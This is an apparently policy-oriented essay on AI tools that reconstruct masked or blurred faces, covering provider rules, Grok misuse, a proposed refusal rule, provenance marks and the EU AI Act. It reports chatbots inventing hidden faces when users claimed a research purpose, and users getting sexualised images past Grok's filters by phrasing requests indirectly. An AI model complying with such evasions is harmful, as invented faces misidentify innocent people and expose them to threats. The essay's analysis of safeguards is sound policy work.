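Google's support page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is broader than the policy it explains. It lists using someone's image without their consent as a misuse that Google looks for, which seems to cover unmasking. But Google allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and the people unmasking the agent would have said that their use qualified.

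OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without explicit consent, which clearly covers these requests. Read literally, the rule would also have banned repairing photographs of dead relatives or cropping a friend out of a holiday snapshot. The November 2026 policies limit the ban to uses that could confuse people about what is authentic, and it is unclear whether the older rule still applies.

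Companies have been more cautious about identifying faces than about generating them. In 2023 OpenAI held back face recognition in ChatGPT, partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* states that Claude refuses to name people in pictures. However, in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in a street photograph, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to identify them.

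Even if a chatbot refuses to name people, a user can have it draw a face and then use a separate search engine to find someone who looks like it, which is probably what led to Grove. The chatbot's maker doesn't see the search, and the search engine's operator may not know that a chatbot made up the mouth.

Claude cannot generate or edit images, so it can't enhance or reconstruct a face itself. But it can write code, so a user could ask it to set up a face-restoration program. Anthropic's ban on building surveillance tools might cover that request if the user explained what the program was for.

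### What the tools have done

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all filled in hidden faces for Cooper and Farid, who had said the request was for academic research. Grok also produced unmasked faces for X users who hadn't made that claim. Anyone can claim to be doing research, so providers shouldn't give a stated purpose much weight.

xAI did tighten Grok's image editing in January 2026, for a different reason. People had been using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 14 January, a week after Good's death, the company announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. The block applied to every user on X, including paying ones.

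In June, researchers told WIRED that Grok's filters had apparently reduced the "undressing" of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users still got explicit pictures by describing what they wanted indirectly. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok and X, alleging that they had misled consumers about their safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company replied that users had deliberately got around its protections and that it had since strengthened them. The courts have not ruled.

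The written policy from xAI (2025) banned stalking, doxing and misleading people about the source of pictures. By August 2026, SpaceXSI had added bans on nudifying real people, impersonating them deceptively, fabricating evidence and removing watermarks. No public version mentions masks or blurred faces. But the January block shows that xAI can block an edit based on what it does to a real person in an uploaded photograph. A filter for mask removal would need the same two inputs, the photograph and the request.

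OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes checks before, during and after generation. One check analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. When OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images, one of its two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, showed the user a forbidden image 1.09% of the time.

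The test categories included sexual content, violence, politics, wrongdoing, and fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. None covered reconstructing a stranger's face, so the 1.09% figure can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT would redraw a suspect. Checking the finished picture would be unlikely to catch a reconstruction, because an invented face looks like any other face. The warning signs are in the uploaded image, which may show a camera's time stamp, a mask or a police logo, and in the wording of the request.

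### Five cases and a rule

A useful refusal rule must block portraits like those that led to Grove but still allow family photo repair. Four questions distinguish these cases fairly well.

| Picture | Is the person unknown? | Is the aim to name them? | Who could a mistake harm? | Is there a later check? | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked stranger at a protest | Yes | Usually | Anyone who looks like the portrait | Seldom | Refuse to draw the hidden face |
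| Blurred suspect from a police appeal | Yes | Yes | Anyone who looks like the portrait | Police check tips, but other people may act first | Refuse to redraw the face, offer conventional enhancement |
| User's late grandmother | No | No | Hardly anyone | Relatives remember her | Restore it, and return the original too |
| Coroner's unidentified body | Yes | Yes | A family given the wrong news | Fingerprints, dental records or DNA | Draw the face for a verified coroner's office |
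| Fictional character | No real person | No | Nobody | Not needed | Draw the face |

A tool should refuse to add identifying features to a picture of a real person if the user doesn't know who the person is, if the result could be used to name them, and if a wrong name could seriously hurt someone. The exception is when someone will reliably check the name, using evidence other than resemblance, before anybody acts on it.

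A user might want to identify an unnamed man in the back row of a 1931 wedding photograph. As with the protester, the user doesn't know who the man is and wants to find out. But a wrong guess would put a mistake in a family tree and wouldn't lead to threats against anyone, so the tool should restore his face. A rule based only on whether the person is unknown would block this request.

An image tool should treat requests to unmask a federal agent and a demonstrator at a protest alike, because officials could use the same chatbot to identify people protesting against them. Some groups, such as the ICE List, check results before publishing a name, but the provider of a public chatbot can't tell which users will.

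For the police appeal, the tool could direct the user to the original pictures and the official tip line. A public chatbot should give the same answer to a police officer who uploads the frame. A trained examiner who follows NIST's guidance and compares every candidate with the original has a stronger case for being allowed to use the tool. OpenAI could require those conditions for approval, since its November 2026 policies ban law-enforcement uses that it has not reviewed and approved. On a plain reading, the suspect portraits that Goodyear police make with ChatGPT would now need that approval.

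A strict consent rule would block the restoration of the grandmother's photograph, because she can't give consent. The possible harm is milder here. Relatives may gradually come to remember the restored smile instead of her real one, and keeping the original beside the restoration reduces that risk. The tool should prompt the family for another good photograph from the same years, if they have one.

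The coroner's case depends on verifying that the user is a coroner. Anthropic runs programmes in which cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards, and an image company could do something similar for coroners. The coroner's office would have to agree to confirm any name by fingerprints, teeth or DNA. The examiner should also tell the tool where injury or decay has changed the face, because the tool will invent those parts.

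Requests to draw a fictional character are easy to allow unless the user uploads a photograph. Someone might upload a still from a robbery and say it shows the villain of a novel. The tool can then offer to draw a new face from a written description, which would meet a novelist's needs without helping someone find the robber.

### Returning something less than a portrait

When a tool refuses a request, the simplest alternative it can offer is conventional enhancement only. It can brighten the frame, crop it and enlarge it by interpolation, and tell the user that it has added no facial features. The result doesn't need a warning, so a screenshot that leaves out the tool's message does no harm. The user can still give the frame to another tool, as they could have done with the original.

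The tool could instead show several different faces that fit the same recording. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar (2015) tested a similar idea with charts and found that people judged how reliable a difference was more accurately from an animation of many possible outcomes than from error bars. Nobody seems to have run that test with faces.

A tool can't simply run the model six times, though. Noa Cohen, Hila Manor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that random restorations of one picture are often nearly identical, because the most common completions dominate. Volunteers in their studies preferred sets of restorations chosen to differ from one another. These sets show the range of possible faces better, but they make rare faces look as likely as common ones. A user who wants a suspect can also screenshot one face and post it alone, probably the one that looks most like the person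 he already had in mind.

Marking the invented regions is easy for a mask, since the tool can record which pixels it filled in and could hatch them or leave them grey. A blurred face is harder because the tool has changed all of it by different amounts. Swami Sankaranarayanan, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) developed a method that estimates a range for each characteristic of a restored picture and draws versions at either end, such as the youngest and oldest faces that would fit. The ranges contain the true value at a rate the user chooses, provided that new pictures resemble the ones used to calibrate the method, which a dark frame from a cheap security camera may not.

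Hatching over the mouth remains visible in a screenshot, but anyone who could ask a chatbot to remove a mask can also ask one to remove the hatching.

A warning fixed in the picture has the same weakness, and people can also crop it out if it sits in a corner, so it would have to run across the face. The wording matters too. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) found that people understood "AI generated" as describing how a picture was made, whereas "manipulated" suggested that it might mislead them. Unlike "A computer made up this face", "AI-enhanced" sounds like praise.

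Visible marks on every output are practical at scale. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes visible and invisible signals on every video from its Sora generator, which the company withdrew in April 2026. OpenAI also kept an internal search tool that could trace a video back to Sora. The maker of a portrait tool could open a similar search to the public, so that a reporter could upload a suspicious face and learn that the tool had generated it. The search could still work on a lightly cropped image or a screenshot, because it compares pictures and doesn't rely on a mark.

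A tool could also return a pencil sketch instead of a photorealistic image, following the recorded hairline and brow and leaving the hidden part of the face blank. The sketch would still look rough in a screenshot, so viewers could still see that the likeness is uncertain.

### Provenance marks and the EU's labelling rules

Most companies have focused on showing where a picture came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record to the file that can show which tool made or edited the picture and which earlier pictures went into it. Adobe calls its version Content Credentials, and Adobe's guidelines forbid users to remove them. OpenAI adds C2PA records to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5, along with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark embedded in the pixels.

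A screenshot creates a new file, so the C2PA record is lost. The SynthID watermark is more likely to survive, but viewers can't see it without running a detector. In the Good case, Gemini did not flag the portrait of the unmasked agent, which came from another company's tool. Since OpenAI adopted SynthID, one detector can recognise pictures from two of the largest makers, but it would still miss pictures from tools that don't use SynthID.

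Even a mark that survives would not distinguish a portrait with invented lips from a photograph with a tidied background. The link to the earlier picture may be the more useful part of the C2PA record. If X or Facebook had used it to show the original frame beside the portrait, viewers of the Kirk pictures could have seen that the flag on the shirt was missing from the portrait.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated or manipulated pictures so that machines can detect them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for tools already on the market. Organisations that publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

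The exceptions fit this subject badly:

- Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. A company could describe "enhance" as standard editing, although a new mouth is a substantial change.
- The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, and most of those who posted unmasked agents would probably have qualified.
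- Neither duty applies to uses that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. A police force might therefore publish a redrawn suspect without a label, and the public is especially likely to trust a picture from the police.

The definition of a deepfake is also awkward. It covers a picture that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A court would probably apply it to a poor portrait of a suspect, because the portrait is still presented as showing a real event. On the narrowest reading, though, the most misleading portraits would be the least clearly covered, because they resemble the suspect least.

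If large companies label their pictures and small companies don't, an unlabelled portrait may also look more trustworthy than it does now. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines without them.

### Objections to refusing

People seldom say why they want a picture, so the tool should judge the upload first. A user who uploads a picture of a masked man and asks "who is this?" has stated a purpose. If the user uploads a blurred face and writes only "sharpen", the tool can return a conventional enhancement and ask whether the user knows the person. Some users will lie, but others will learn from the question that the tool would be guessing, which may be enough for people who thought it recovered the real face.

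A broad filter would mostly refuse harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests to sharpen a face come from people trying to identify a stranger, and a filter stops 90 of them. If it also mistakenly stops 5% of the other 9,900, it blocks 495 harmless requests, about 85% of all its refusals. A filter for mask removal alone could do much better. If 300 of 1,000 such requests were attempts to identify strangers, the same error rates would give 270 correct refusals and 35 mistaken ones. These figures are invented, but they suggest starting with mask removal and answering doubtful requests to sharpen blurred faces with one of the alternatives to refusal.

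*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on OpenAI's launch decisions for image generation, argues that thinking only about the worst case prevents ideas and uses that nobody then notices are missing. This is a good argument against refusing all edits of real people. It is weaker against refusing to reconstruct a face to identify someone, because the picture can't do what the user wants. The essay also describes a list that public figures can join if they don't want the tool to depict them. That doesn't help someone like Grove, who had no reason to join a list before a stranger's invented face happened to look like his.

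The most serious objection is that refusing protects abusive officials, since the agents wore masks and the government withheld their names. Cooper and Farid's figures suggest that a redrawn face might produce a usable lead in a search of a few thousand known employees. But a reporter with such a staff list can search it using the masked photograph and a face-recognition program designed to handle masks. The Minnesota Star Tribune identified Jonathan Ross through a source and court documents, while the portraits directed public anger at two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. A tool that refuses to draw the face can still brighten a badge, enlarge a vehicle number without inventing digits, or draft a public records request.

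Makers of open-weight tools can't see or block requests once the program is on a user's own computer. GFPGAN and CodeFormer, two of the face restoration programs that researchers tested on surveillance pictures, are free to download. The makers can put a warning on the download page, as PULSE's did, and have the program mark each output by default, though a capable user could switch the mark off. Topaz advises against forensic use of its software, but Puloka's lawyers still offered a court a video made with it, which the judge excluded.

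A refusal by the large chatbots would therefore not stop a determined group such as the ICE List, whose partner runs its own software. It would affect people who post a request to Grok under a video of a killing and get back a face that thousands can see within minutes. Few of these users would install a restoration program that afternoon, and a newspaper may publish the right name before those who do have finished.
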